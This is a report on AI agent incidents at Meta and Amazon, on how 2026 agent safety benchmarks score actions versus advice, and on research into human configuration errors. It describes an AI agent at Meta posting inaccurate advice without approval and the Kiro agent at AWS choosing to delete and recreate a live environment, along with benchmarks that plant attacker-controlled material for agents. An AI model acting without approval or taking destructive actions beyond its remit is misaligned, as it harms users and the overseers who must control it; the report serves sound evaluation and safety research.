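# Evaluating AI agents for harms that pass through the people who carry out their advice

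## How AI advice causes harm through the person who follows it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, usually with tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. Companies use agents to write software, run servers and answer employees' technical questions. An agent with tools can do damage directly, for example by deleting files it should have kept. It can also do damage through a person. The agent recommends a change to a computer system, someone with the necessary access makes the change, and the system then fails or gives unauthorized people access. Two incidents that became public in March 2026, one at Meta and one at Amazon, happened this way.

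### The forum answer at Meta

The Meta incident began when an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse the question. The agent then posted a reply without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which broke the story from internal messages and an incident report. An employee followed the reply's inaccurate advice, and for almost two hours people at the company had access to company and user data they were not authorised to see, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

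Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its internal scale. A spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". Similarly, Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* cites reporting by The Information, whose source knew of no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access or that the data had become public.

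In Engadget's account, the employee who acted was the one who had asked the question. The public evidence indicates that this employee knew the answer came from a machine. Clayton told The Verge that the employee was "fully aware" of dealing with an automated bot, citing a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, which summarises The Information's report, also mentions a label marking the post as AI-generated. The label is therefore fairly well attested, but the employee's awareness rests on Meta's word, since neither outlet quotes the employee. Such a label also need not show whether the engineer who ran the agent had checked the answer before it appeared.

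Clayton defended the agent by arguing that it had taken no technical action. It had posted inaccurate advice, which Clayton said a human could also have done, and the engineer who acted on the advice could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks. Both points are probably right as far as they go. But The Verge objected that a human might have tested the answer further and used fuller judgement before sharing it. The sequence of events partly supports this objection, because the agent posted the answer before the engineer who ran it, the natural first reviewer, could review it. As The Verge noted, though, it is unclear whether that engineer had planned to post the answer anyway. One incident cannot show whether agents give bad advice more often than engineers do. That comparison needs a human baseline, meaning the error rate of people's own advice, measured in the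 same way.

The press and the company also used the word "action" differently. The Information reported that an agent "taking action without approval" led to the exposure, while Clayton said that the agent did nothing except respond. The two descriptions are compatible because the unapproved action was the agent's forum post, and the employee made the change that opened the data.

The details of that change are not public. Meta has not released its incident report, and the accounts in The Verge, Engadget and The Decoder do not identify the command, setting or access rule involved. They also omit the wording of the advice and the number of people who gained access. Engadget describes a "domino effect" and The Decoder a chain reaction, so the first change apparently set off others, but neither explains how. According to Engadget, Meta's internal report cited additional, unspecified issues that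 led to the breach, so the bad advice may have been only one of several things that had to go wrong.

### The outdated wiki at Amazon

The Amazon case is known mainly from the company's own account, which it published to contradict the press. In early March 2026 its retail website failed repeatedly. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times's count of four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure on Thursday 5 March that locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices. The newspaper had also seen internal briefings for a meeting the following Tuesday about the outages. According to the summary of its report in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the briefings described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one affected a great deal at once, and listed "Gen-AI assisted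 changes" among the factors.

Someone removed the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. Fortune (2026) notes that both CNBC and the Financial Times had viewed documents with the original wording, so there is little doubt about what it said. The reason for the change is unclear. An author may have corrected a mistaken diagnosis or wanted to avoid an embarrassing one.

Amazon replied in a post on its corporate site on 11 March (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*). The company said that none of the incidents had involved AI-written code and only one had involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", saying that its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. It said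 it had since updated its internal guidance.

Amazon admitted that an outage occurred after an engineer followed wrong advice from an AI tool. This case is firm because the company was trying to play down the part of AI when it admitted it. The number of incidents with AI among their causes remains in dispute, since the deleted line pointed to a pattern and Amazon admitted to only one case. Much of the dispute concerns other matters. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's technology, wanted senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied introducing such a rule and said that the newspaper had corrected some of its first assertions.

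The claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is harder to accept. Amazon's post describes four contributing conditions: an outdated page, a tool that drew a wrong conclusion from it, an engineer who followed that conclusion, and systems that let the mistake spread. The engineer would presumably not have made this error without the wrong advice, and tighter limits on what a single change could affect would have kept the error small. Amazon uses the word "cause" only for the engineer's error and the missing limits. Quinn, a consultant on cloud costs and a sharp critic of the company, wrote that this is "not the defense Amazon thinks it is". Amazon's emphasis makes some sense, since limiting the spread of mistakes protects against bad advice from any source, human or machine. That is a reason to fix the limits first, but the wrong advice still contributed to the error.

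Amazon has not said which outage this was, so nobody outside the company can measure the harm. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives reported figures for two failures, with about 120,000 lost orders on 2 March and a further 6.3 million on 5 March. Either figure, or neither, might belong to the incident with the wiki. The advice, the change the engineer made and the name of the tool are not public either. The type of tool is also uncertain, because Roytburg quoted Amazon's post on 12 March with the words "an agent", while the post on Amazon's site has "an AI tool", which could describe a much simpler assistant that looks up documents and answers questions.

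### The AWS outage in which the agent acted

A third incident, at Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2025, shows the direct route for comparison. It involved Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon both uses and sells. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, this caused a 13-hour interruption. An AWS spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that an outage had hit a single cost-management service. The service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, and the outage affected it in mainland China.

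Amazon again blamed a person, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or with manual work. According to a further statement that The Stack quotes, the engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected". A role is a set of access rights that a person or program takes on to do a job. The Financial Times's account is compatible with this but adds that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The agent therefore had the engineer's overly broad role. The engineer also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

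Amazon's statement explains why the deletion was possible, but not why the agent chose it. Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, but it has not said whether the engineer approved this action or had switched the requests off. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests the requests were off, though the remark covered two outages. The company's internal report could settle this, but AWS never shared it publicly, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

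Even less is known about the other outage in that remark. The Financial Times linked it to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. Amazon therefore disputed where the event happened but left open what part the AI tool played in it.

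### Configurations, permissions and human executors

A configuration is the settings that determine how software or a device behaves, and a permission is a rule that sets who or what may read, change or run something. A misconfiguration is a setting or permission whose value makes a system fail or leaves it exposed, even if the software has no bug. The over-broad role at AWS is a clear example, because by Amazon's account the access system worked as designed and someone had given it the wrong values. At Meta, staff gained access they should not have had, so the result was in effect a misconfiguration of permissions, whatever the employee typed to cause it. Amazon has published too little about the retail incident to show whether the engineer changed a setting, ran a command or did something else.

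The order of events also differs, because the misconfiguration at AWS came first and gave the agent its access, while the one at Meta came last and resulted from the advice.

A human executor is a person who carries out an AI system's advice themselves, using their own access rights. The employee at Meta and the engineer in Amazon's retail business were human executors, but the engineer at AWS was not, because Kiro made the change. Someone who only clicks "approve" while an agent does the work is a borderline case, because they make a decision, as an executor does, but the agent determines the exact form of the action and carries it out.

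People who carry out an agent's advice should be considered separately from other users because of their access rights. Restricting an agent's own account, the usual way to make it safer, does not prevent harm through advice, because the person who follows the advice acts with their own permissions. Nik Kairinos, the head of an AI safety company, observed in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent at Meta needed no special access rights to bring about the breach, so long as a person believed what it wrote. Requiring a second engineer to review a change before it goes live could stop both an agent's deletion and a colleague who is about to follow bad advice. After the Kiro outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems customers depend on. The Stack pointed out, however, that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether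 the rule covers access by an agent.

### The five steps from advice to harm

Harm through a person who follows AI advice happens in five steps. An AI system gives advice, a person decides to follow it, the person acts, the action changes a system, and the changed system causes harm. The table breaks down the three incidents by these steps.

| Step | Meta, March 2026 | Amazon retail, March 2026 | AWS and Kiro, December 2025 |
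|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Inaccurate answer on a forum; wording not public | Inaccurate advice from an outdated wiki; wording not public | None reported; engineers gave the agent the task |
| Decision | Employee followed it, aware that it came from an AI, according to Meta | Engineer followed it; reasons not public | Whether the engineer approved the deletion is not public |
| Action | Made by the employee; exact change not public | Made by the engineer; exact change not public | Made by Kiro, which deleted and recreated an environment |
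| Changed system | Staff had access to data beyond their authorisation | Not public | Cost Explorer interrupted in mainland China |
| Harm | Exposure for almost two hours; no known misuse | Outage of unknown size | 13-hour interruption; no customer enquiries, according to Amazon |

The steps need to be examined separately because each can go right or wrong independently of the others. For example, advice inferred from an outdated wiki page may have been correct when someone wrote the page, and wrong only for the system as it stood in March 2026. A reviewer who saw only the text of the answer might have passed it. Judging advice about a configuration requires knowing the configuration's current state.

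Whether a person acts on advice, called uptake, depends on the person and on the workplace. At Meta, an employee acted on an AI's answer even though it was labeled and the employee apparently knew its source. A warning that an answer comes from an AI gives the reader a reason to check it but no means of doing so, and the employee had presumably asked the question because they did not know the answer. Employers also influence how much their staff rely on such tools. Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80 percent weekly use as it pushed employees to adopt Kiro, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Nobody has shown that this goal contributed to either Amazon incident, but it does show that the decision to trust a tool is not always left to the individual engineer.

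A person can follow good advice badly, or follow bad advice but happen to leave out the dangerous part. Amazon's phrase "user error" could mean that the engineer correctly followed wrong instructions or that the engineer made a separate mistake, and these would call for different remedies. Only a record of both the advice and the commands the engineer ran could show which happened. This ambiguity does not arise in the Kiro case, because the agent both chose and performed the deletion. Whether the agent or a person acts also affects what safety tests can catch. A test that grades agents only on their own actions would have caught Kiro's deletion, but at Meta it could have caught at most an unapproved forum post.

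A single action can also change more of a system than the person intended, as the domino effect at Meta shows. Even if Meta published a description of the first setting, readers could not tell from it what ended up exposed. Someone would have to inspect the system afterwards to find out.

Harm is the last step, and a bad configuration does not always lead to it. At Meta, data was open to the wrong people for almost two hours, but none of them are reported to have taken advantage. Engadget's writer attributed this to "dumb luck" more than anything else. Whether such an episode counts as harm or only as exposure to it is partly a matter of definition, but evaluators should record the two separately, because the same configuration could have a very different result on another day. Companies' severity ratings are a poor substitute for such records, because they don't count the people affected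 or the money lost, and their levels differ between companies. SEV1 is the second-highest level at Meta, while Roytburg describes Sev 1 at Amazon as the most severe.

The three incidents are also limited as evidence because each became public through a visible failure and through people inside the company who talked to reporters or gave them documents. An engineer who doubts a wrong answer and looks elsewhere causes no outage or incident report, nor does one who follows bad advice on a system where the mistake doesn't matter. Incidents like those at Meta and Amazon therefore show that the whole sequence can occur in large, well-staffed technology companies, but controlled tests are needed to measure how often it occurs and at which step it usually stops.

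## What current safety tests of AI agents score

Safety tests for AI agents focus on damage the agent does itself. They rely on own-action scoring, which grades an agent only on what it did, such as its tool calls and their effects. A tool call is a command the agent sends to a program, for example to edit a file or query a database. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of the software behind agent tests, a benchmark usually runs the agent's tool calls in a simulated environment and grades either the state the calls leave behind or the results they return.

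Testing agents for harmful actions corrects a weakness of tests designed for chatbots, which look for harmful text. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, an agent could answer politely while sending confidential data out through a tool call, and a test of its text would miss that. But a test for harmful actions can pass an agent that only gives dangerous advice. A test for harmful text may pass it too, because advice to widen an access rule looks much like any other technical answer.

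Five benchmarks from 2026 score agents on their own actions, but they differ in how strictly they do so. Some count harm only when the agent caused a harmful result, while others can also count what it wrote.

### Benchmarks that require a harmful result

*EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies one of the strictest rules for counting an attack as successful. It gave agents harmless tasks in disposable Windows environments, where an attacker controlled some of the material the agents would read. Each of the 450 cases targets one technical effect, such as unauthorized access or data tampering. An attack succeeds only if scripts written for the case confirm that effect by checking a log of system events, the agent's record and the final state of the environment; "textual compliance or attempted harmful action alone is insufficient".

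The benchmark also has an autograder, a language model that rates the harm in each run from 0 to 10, with instructions to use "concrete actions and system evidence before prose". A score of 1 or 2 covers "suspicious text" and failed attempts without side effects, while a 9 requires confirmed damage such as data theft or destruction. Harmful advice without a harmful tool call would therefore not count as a successful attack. Its harm score should be at most 2, or 0 if the autograder classified none of the text as suspicious.

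Kuang and colleagues limit which effects count. If an agent overwrites a configuration file, they count the overwriting as the effect and record any later failure of the service separately, without changing the label. The effect must also come from the agent's own execution, which rules out changes that a person makes on its advice. No person takes part in the runs, because the researchers switched off the usual prompts for human approval of tool calls.

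*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. All 300 tasks begin with a harmless instruction, and the danger comes from the surroundings or from the result of doing the task. Experts listed the harmful behaviors for each task. An autograder scores 250 of the tasks by comparing the agent's record with those lists, and the position of a click determines the score in the other 50. An action counts as unsafe "only if it produces a concrete harmful outcome", so an agent that opens a fraudulent website but enters no personal information counts as safe.

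Advice in a closing message would normally count as safe under this rule too, unless the experts had listed that kind of text as harmful in advance. The benchmark has categories for misinformation and harassment, for example, and Ding and colleagues fault one model for writing a trading guide to a site that it had recognized as a gambling platform. The guide was advice, and it counted as harmful although nobody had followed it. But it was easy to foresee because the user had asked for it. A wrong step in an otherwise ordinary technical answer is much harder to list in advance.

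*REDAgentBench* (2026), according to a technical blog's summary, is a third benchmark of this kind, with 1,661 adversarial cases involving services such as email, browsing and banking. It confirms harm by inspecting the state of the environment as well as the conversation. Because it counts harmful executions, it presumably doesn't count advice that the agent leaves to someone else to carry out.

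### Benchmarks that can count text

In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make harmful choices when there is no attacker and no malicious request. Each agent receives a role, workplace logs, messages between staff and a set of tools. An autograder then reads the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final message, and gives one yes-or-no answer for whether the agent took the specific risky action the scenario was built around and another for whether it considered that action.

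According to the paper's description of the method, the risky action can appear in the final message as well as in a tool call. Some of the examples are a form of advice, such as "false medical advice" and "dangerous DIY projects" in the category for encouraging violence and self-harm. But the autograder is instructed to disregard actions that "may potentially lead to this risk", along with any risk other than the one named for the scenario. Advice to loosen a permission only potentially leads to a data leak, since someone has to follow it first, so the autograder would probably answer "no". False medical advice also causes harm only when someone follows it, so it is unclear how an autograder should reconcile that example with the instruction.

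A "no" is reasonable in a case like Meta's because Chen and colleagues study harmful choices by agents that work properly, and they classify errors due to limited ability as malfunctions. An inaccurate technical answer would usually count as a malfunction, so their benchmark is not designed to measure it.

The rubric in *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) leaves the most room for scoring advice. The test cuts recorded agent sessions off at a critical moment and asks 20 models for the next thought and the next action, without running any tools. Three language models from different companies then vote on whether the action is safe, using the action as "the sole basis for classification". An action can be a tool call, a command or a written response, so the rubric can cover advice as well as what the agent does itself. An action also counts as "unsafe" if it "contributes toward,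 advances, or fails to prevent the risky outcome". If the agent proposes a different course, the graders judge the proposal itself.

Harmful advice could therefore count as unsafe in AURA-Eval even without a tool call. This matters because the strongest models often made proposals. When there was no safe way to carry out a request, these models offered or took an alternative in roughly 27 to 31 percent of cases, more often than they did anything else. The autograders generally rated the alternatives safe.

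The autograders work from a written explanation of the scenario's risk, so they can pass advice that is dangerous for some other reason. The test also ends after one step, before anyone could question or act on the advice. Using open-ended responses makes the scoring somewhat less reliable, too. When Shang and colleagues compared a panel of five autograders with human raters, the panel and the raters agreed on safety in 66 of 84 samples, or 78.6 percent.

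The table lists the five rules. Its last column gives the author's inferences about how each rule applies to harmful advice given without a harmful tool call.

| Benchmark | What the agent gets | What is recorded, and who or what grades it | Result for harmful advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRiskBench, by Kuang and colleagues | Harmless task, with some material under an attacker's control | Tool calls, system events and final state; scripts and an autograder | No successful attack; harm score of 0 to 2 out of 10 |
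| Desktop test by Ding and colleagues | Harmless task on a desktop computer | The agent's steps; an autograder with expert notes, or the position of a click | Safe, unless the notes list the text as harmful |
| *REDAgentBench* | Adversarial cases in simulated services | Conversation and state of the environment; a check of that state | Presumably no harmful execution |
| Workplace scenarios by Chen and colleagues | Role, logs, messages and tools | Reasoning, tool calls and final message; an autograder | Usually "no"; possibly "yes" if the text is itself the named risk |
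| AURA-Eval, by Shang and colleagues | Recorded session, cut off at a decision | Next thought and next action; three autograders | Unsafe if it advances the risk described for the scenario |

### Credit for warning or asking the user

Several benchmarks grade what an agent tells a person, but mainly to reward caution. In AURA-Eval, a warning, a refusal or a request for confirmation can all count as safe. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents together with human participants or stand-ins for them, treats a sensitive operation as unsafe if the agent performs it "without first confirming with the User". A run with any unsafe action fails this part of the test, even if the final state is later corrected. In an example from *LPS-Bench* (2026), the safe agent asks about the group, the payment method and the date before making a booking.

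Handing a decision to a person makes sense when they know something the agent does not, such as the date of a trip. It helps less when they came to the agent for the answer. The AURA-Eval autograders have to judge whether a confirmation would resolve the risk, which depends on who is asked. The Meta employee might well have confirmed the bad change. A test that rewards an agent for not acting could also give a higher score to an agent that tells the user to run a dangerous command than to one that runs it, although the system would end up in the same state if the user followed the advice.

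*ATBench* (2026) comes closer to the problem of advice because one of its examples takes into account how people might act on an agent's message. A user asks an agent to collect online discussions about the safety of mixing chemicals and send a summary by text message. The agent declines to send safety instructions based only on unverified sources. The benchmark counts this as safe because such advice could cause physical harm if people received it as "actionable instructions". But sending the message would have been a tool call. If the agent had given the same summary in its reply, there would have been no separate action to grade.

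Another partial exception is *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), which measures what an agent "says and does" when it cannot or should not do the work as requested. This is a different problem from giving a wrong answer to a reasonable question.

### Why designers score actions

Designers have good reasons for this rule. Actions are observable, and Ding and colleagues score concrete outcomes because that leaves graders less room to disagree. Text is also a poor guide to what an agent does. In about 18 percent of the confirmed harmful executions in *REDAgentBench*, the agent had already stated the constraint it then broke. Reading the conversation alone also gave a harm rate 8 to 12 percentage points lower than inspecting the environment. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) also assesses real effects on the environment, using fixed rules and an autograder.

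Actions in a simulated environment can also be repeated. Kuang and colleagues tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, on the same frozen cases, and started each of the 4,050 runs in a fresh environment. If each run had needed a human executor, the researchers would have had to recruit people for thousands of sessions, and participants would have remembered any case they had already seen.

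The third reason is attribution. In EvoRiskBench, the attacker cannot call the tools directly, so a harmful effect must have come through the agent. When a person carries out the agent's advice, the effect also depends on that person, and test designers would have to decide how much of it to attribute to the agent. Amazon and its critics disagreed about this after the outage involving the outdated wiki.

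However, scoring actions is less objective than it may seem. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* reports confirmed defects in four published benchmarks. One of them, MedAgentBench, tests agents on simulated medical records. In one operation, the agent receives a message that its change went through even though no record changed, and the grader scores the message. A final-state check, which inspects the system after the episode instead of judging the conversation, would have exposed the mismatch.

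Scoring agents on their own actions has also found serious problems. In EvoRiskBench, for example, attacks succeeded in 37.5 percent of all runs. But a low rate is not evidence about the advice a model gives. Claude Opus 5 had a rate of only 4.4 percent, which Kuang and colleagues attribute partly to safety mechanisms that often refused or interrupted risky operations. Those mechanisms limited what the model did with its tools. The attack success rate does not measure whether the model would have given a user sound instructions for the same operations.

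### The Meta incident under a published rubric

The Meta incident shows how much a score depends on the choice of rubric. The scores below are the author's reading of the published rules, because neither research team has scored the incident. EvoRiskBench covers only attacks, and nobody has reported an attacker at Meta, so strictly the incident falls outside its scope. But the harm scale does not depend on an attacker, and the instructions require the autograder to determine itself whether a record is benign or malicious.

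The agent's record would contain the question, the agent's analysis and the forum post, but not the employee's change, which the employee made separately. The advice would score 0 if the autograder classified it as an ordinary wrong answer, and 1 or 2 if it flagged the text as suspicious. The autograder might add points because the agent posted without approval, but it would add the same points if the answer had been correct.

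If the agent had instead changed the setting itself and exposed the same data to the same employees for the same two hours, its action would fit the scale's description for a 7 or 8, "unauthorized command execution, or major boundary violation". That is at least five points higher than the score for the advice alone.

AURA-Eval could give a different result. If the explanation of the scenario's risk included the possibility that following a wrong answer might expose internal data, the autograders should mark the forum post unsafe because it would advance that risk. To write that explanation, someone would need to know which setting the advice concerned and what the setting protected, and Meta has not published either detail.

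## What research on misconfiguration has found

Neither Meta nor Amazon has published exactly what its employee changed, but researchers have been collecting cases of misconfiguration for more than two decades. They have used companies' failure records, questions that administrators post online, and an experiment in which administrators repaired faulty systems. Although none of this research tested advice from AI agents, it documents the mistakes people make when they change configurations and helps explain why many of those mistakes go unnoticed.

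### How often configuration errors cause failures

Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003), in *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, studied 138 failures at three large, unnamed internet services: a web portal, a global content-hosting service, and a service whose users mostly read data. Operator error, a mistake by the staff who run the service, was the largest cause of failure at two of the three. At the third, network problems caused 76 percent of failures.

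More than half of the operator errors behind these failures were configuration errors, and at one service nearly all of them were. Most happened during ordinary maintenance, such as replacing hardware or upgrading software, and only a few happened while someone was fixing another problem. Operator errors often took much longer to repair than other kinds of failure.

Despite these figures, hardware and software problems were more frequent than operators' mistakes, but spare components usually took over before users were affected. Spare components gave much less protection against operators' mistakes because, as Oppenheimer and colleagues explain, operators tend to work on files that affect all or much of a service. A service with two copies of a server can keep running if one fails, but a wrong value in a settings file that both copies use will break both.

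In *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems*, Yin, Ma and colleagues (2011) examined 546 configuration errors, 309 from a commercial system and 237 from open-source software. Depending on the system, 70.0 to 85.5 percent were mistakes in setting parameters, which are named options that take a value. Between 38.1 and 53.7 percent of those parameter mistakes involved illegal values, which a program can detect by checking each value against a rule. The rest, roughly half, involved values that were legal but wrong for the situation.

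Configuration problems made up 27 percent of technical support cases at a large American storage company, according to *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016). The same paper cites a study of Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, in which misconfigurations were the leading cause of failures by both number of cases and support time.

All of these percentages are shares of problems. The researchers did not count the configuration changes people made correctly, so their figures don't show how often people make mistakes when changing a setting, which is the rate a human baseline for AI advice would need.

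### Four root causes

In *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues sorted 772 misconfiguration cases by root cause. They started with 168,054 posts from two question-and-answer sites and from developers' own support channels, covering widely used software such as the MySQL database and the Apache web server. They kept only cases in which the person asking had accepted an answer and a configuration change could solve the problem. Two people classified each case independently. The counts for the four causes add up to 802, so some cases may have been counted under more than one cause, and the shares are best treated as approximate.

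The largest group, resource unavailability (272 cases, or 35 percent), covers settings that refer to a file, network port or other resource that the software cannot use. In about two-thirds of these cases, the resource did not exist under the name or address given. In another quarter, a security rule blocked access to it. For example, one user did not know that a firewall was blocking port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, and saw only that connections timed out.

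Configuration semantic misinterpretation (259 cases, 34 percent) means that someone misunderstood what an option does or which value would have the effect they wanted. For example, a MySQL user tried to turn off network connections to a database by disabling the lines that set its port and address. Without those lines, MySQL went back to its default network settings. The user should have turned on the separate "skip-networking" option.

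In a constraint violation (171 cases, 22 percent), a setting breaks a rule that the developers built into the software. Some violations are typing errors, and others break a rule that involves two settings. Another MySQL user set the amount of data that the database reads at a time above the maximum size of the packets it can send, and the database broke down while importing data. User manuals often leave such rules out.

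The smallest group is component integration errors (100 cases, 13 percent), in which the parts of a system do not fit together. One user configured the web server Nginx to use a version of an encryption protocol that needed at least version 1.1.1 of OpenSSL, an encryption library, but the operating system came with version 1.0.2k. The user received only the message "The connection was reset", with no information about versions.

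Many of these mistakes depend on when someone made the change. Software upgrades led to 33 of the 58 cases in which component versions did not match. Other users used an old version's syntax or tried to set an option that the developers had removed. Instructions can therefore become wrong without anyone editing them, as apparently happened with the outdated wiki page at Amazon.

People also copy mistakes along with instructions. A Hadoop user pasted configuration text from an online source into four files, leaving the same enclosing tag twice in each, and the software stopped with a fatal error. That error was obvious, but in 112 of the 259 cases of misread semantics, the system behaved differently from what the user wanted without crashing or showing any other obvious symptom.

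The true share of silent errors is probably higher, because every case in the collection began with a person who noticed a problem and asked for help. If the MySQL user had never checked whether network connections were off, Liu and colleagues would have had no post to find.

### Permissions that grant too much

Permissions need separate treatment because a change that solves the problem a person was given can also create a worse one. Typically, a system refuses a legitimate request with a message such as "access denied", and an administrator has to allow that request without also allowing others.

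*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined 486 randomly selected posts about these issues, most of them from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. In 38.1 percent of cases, the fix introduced a security misconfiguration, according to a summary in *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023). Poor error messages partly explain this. If a message doesn't identify the rule that blocked the request, the administrator has to guess, and may loosen one rule after another until the request succeeds.

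Shen and colleagues describe a common case in which a web server cannot open a page because it lacks permission to pass through one of the folders above it. Forum posts often recommend a command that removes the protection from every file and folder below a user's home directory. A much narrower fix gives only the web server's account permission to pass through the one folder. The page loads with either fix, so the person who reported the problem cannot tell them apart.

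A fix that grants too much access looks successful because people complain when a system locks them out but rarely notice or report having more access than they should. The excess may be discovered only after an attacker has used it. A fix's popularity doesn't show that it is safe, either. In one discussion about the Apache web server, the answer with the most votes was to switch off access control completely.

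Shen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 11 professionals and 9 graduate students, all with relevant experience. Each participant had to fix five access problems on a test machine and could search the web for help. For two or three of the problems, they also received a report from Multiview, a program that works out several ways to allow the blocked request and lists what else each change would open up. A security expert judged 44 percent of the fixes made without the report to be insecure, compared with 2 percent of those made with it. Participants also finished 62 percent faster on average when they had the report.

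In one problem, a student volunteer needed to see the current year's applications to a graduate school. Seven of the ten participants without the report made a security mistake. Four added the volunteer to the group of admissions officers, who could also open sensitive files such as financial records. In another problem, three participants copied commands from forums and so let every user of the machine pass through all the folders involved. Nobody made a security mistake in the easiest problem.

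The experiment suggests that written advice can make changes safer or less safe, although it was small, its designers were testing their own tool, and a single expert rated safety. Forum answers led some participants to make unsafe changes, while a report listing side effects prevented nearly all such changes. The report helped only people who used it. One participant ignored the part about what the change would affect and still made the volunteer an admissions officer.

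Access control also causes trouble for people trying to make a system safer. In *From Paranoia to Compliance*, Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues (2025) analysed 316 Stack Exchange questions about system hardening (configuring a system to resist attacks). Access control came up in 88 of them (27.8 percent), just behind the deployment of software and services, with 91. People who asked for help choosing between options were most often unsure about permissions. Another 17 questions rested on a false assumption, and 12 of those concerned access control.

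Busch and colleagues warn against reading these counts as statistics, because they chose the posts to explore the kinds of difficulty people have. Posts also come only from people who got stuck and decided to ask in public, so the counts are likely to miss administrators who confidently grant too much access.

### Knowledge, pressure and the workplace

Desolda, Greco and colleagues (2025), in *MORPHEUS*, reviewed research on the human side of computer security and linked 50 human factors to six threats, including misconfiguration. They separate factors that act directly on a decision, such as what a person knows or feels at the time, from background factors such as personality and the organisation. For instance, an administrator may choose a bad setting because they lack the knowledge to choose a better one, and the background factor may be that their employer assigned them the task without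 training.

One earlier framework treats time pressure as a cause of insecure behaviour, and another covers stress, fear and fatigue. Time pressure plausibly matters for permissions in particular. Shen and colleagues note that administrators who must restore access quickly may settle for a workaround, and the widest permission is often the quickest to set.

There is less evidence on misconfiguration itself. Desolda and colleagues call the area under-researched, and most of the earlier reviews they describe concern phishing, malware or passwords. Findings from those areas may not apply to misconfiguration. For example, one review found that people with advanced computer knowledge were more vulnerable to malware, perhaps because they overestimated what they knew or encountered more threats, but this does not show that expert administrators choose worse settings.

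Busch and colleagues report that many of the operators in *Investigating system operators' perspective on security misconfigurations* (Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues, 2018) said they had encountered security misconfigurations, and a third said they had suffered incidents as a result.

The posts that Busch and colleagues collected show how some of these situations arise. One person wrote "I'm not a Linux/Solaris guy" and explained that they had just been assigned an item on a hardening checklist. Another applied a rule meant for servers to employees' workstations. It stopped people from shutting down a computer without logging in, and the employees complained. A third entered firewall commands for a hardening task and lost their connection to the server as soon as one command took effect.

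All three were following written instructions whose purpose or effects they did not fully understand. Busch and colleagues conclude that people often apply such guides blindly. Employers and regulators contribute to this, since 46 of the questions came from people trying to comply with a standard, a guideline or a regulation. An operator in that situation can complete every item on the list without knowing what the changes did.

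These people only partly resemble the human executors at Meta and Amazon, because a published guide gives every reader the same text, while an AI agent can answer follow-up questions and adapt its advice to the user's system. Studies of published guides cannot show whether this makes people more or less careful, so answering that question requires experiments with AI advice.

### Whether users or software are to blame

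Desolda and colleagues cite a finding that almost 88 percent of security breaches stem from human error. Such figures depend heavily on how researchers assign causes. Oppenheimer and colleagues attributed each failure to the first component that failed and counted operators as components.

A data loss at one service that Oppenheimer and colleagues studied shows how difficult that can be. A configuration problem had stopped the tape backups of a database for a year and a half. Staff gave the problem low priority because a second machine received a copy of the data every night. One evening the disk holding the original failed. Later that evening, before anyone noticed, an operator reinstalled the second machine and erased the last copy. The researchers classed both the neglected backup and the reinstallation as operator errors, though "arguably understandable ones".

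Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations*, argue that software developers should take much more responsibility for misconfigurations. They reason that a misconfiguration is an error only because it does not meet the developers' requirements, so developers should first ask whether those requirements are reasonable. Users did not write the code and often cannot read it. Developers also design their software to cope with hardware and network faults, but often assume that every setting will be correct.

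Xu and colleagues' clearest example is OpenLDAP, a program that manages directories of users. It crashed shortly after starting if someone set the number of "listener threads" above 16. The manual did not mention the limit, and the only message was "Segmentation fault", which usually points to a software bug. When the researchers reported the problem, the developer refused to change either the code or the manual because the setting was invalid.

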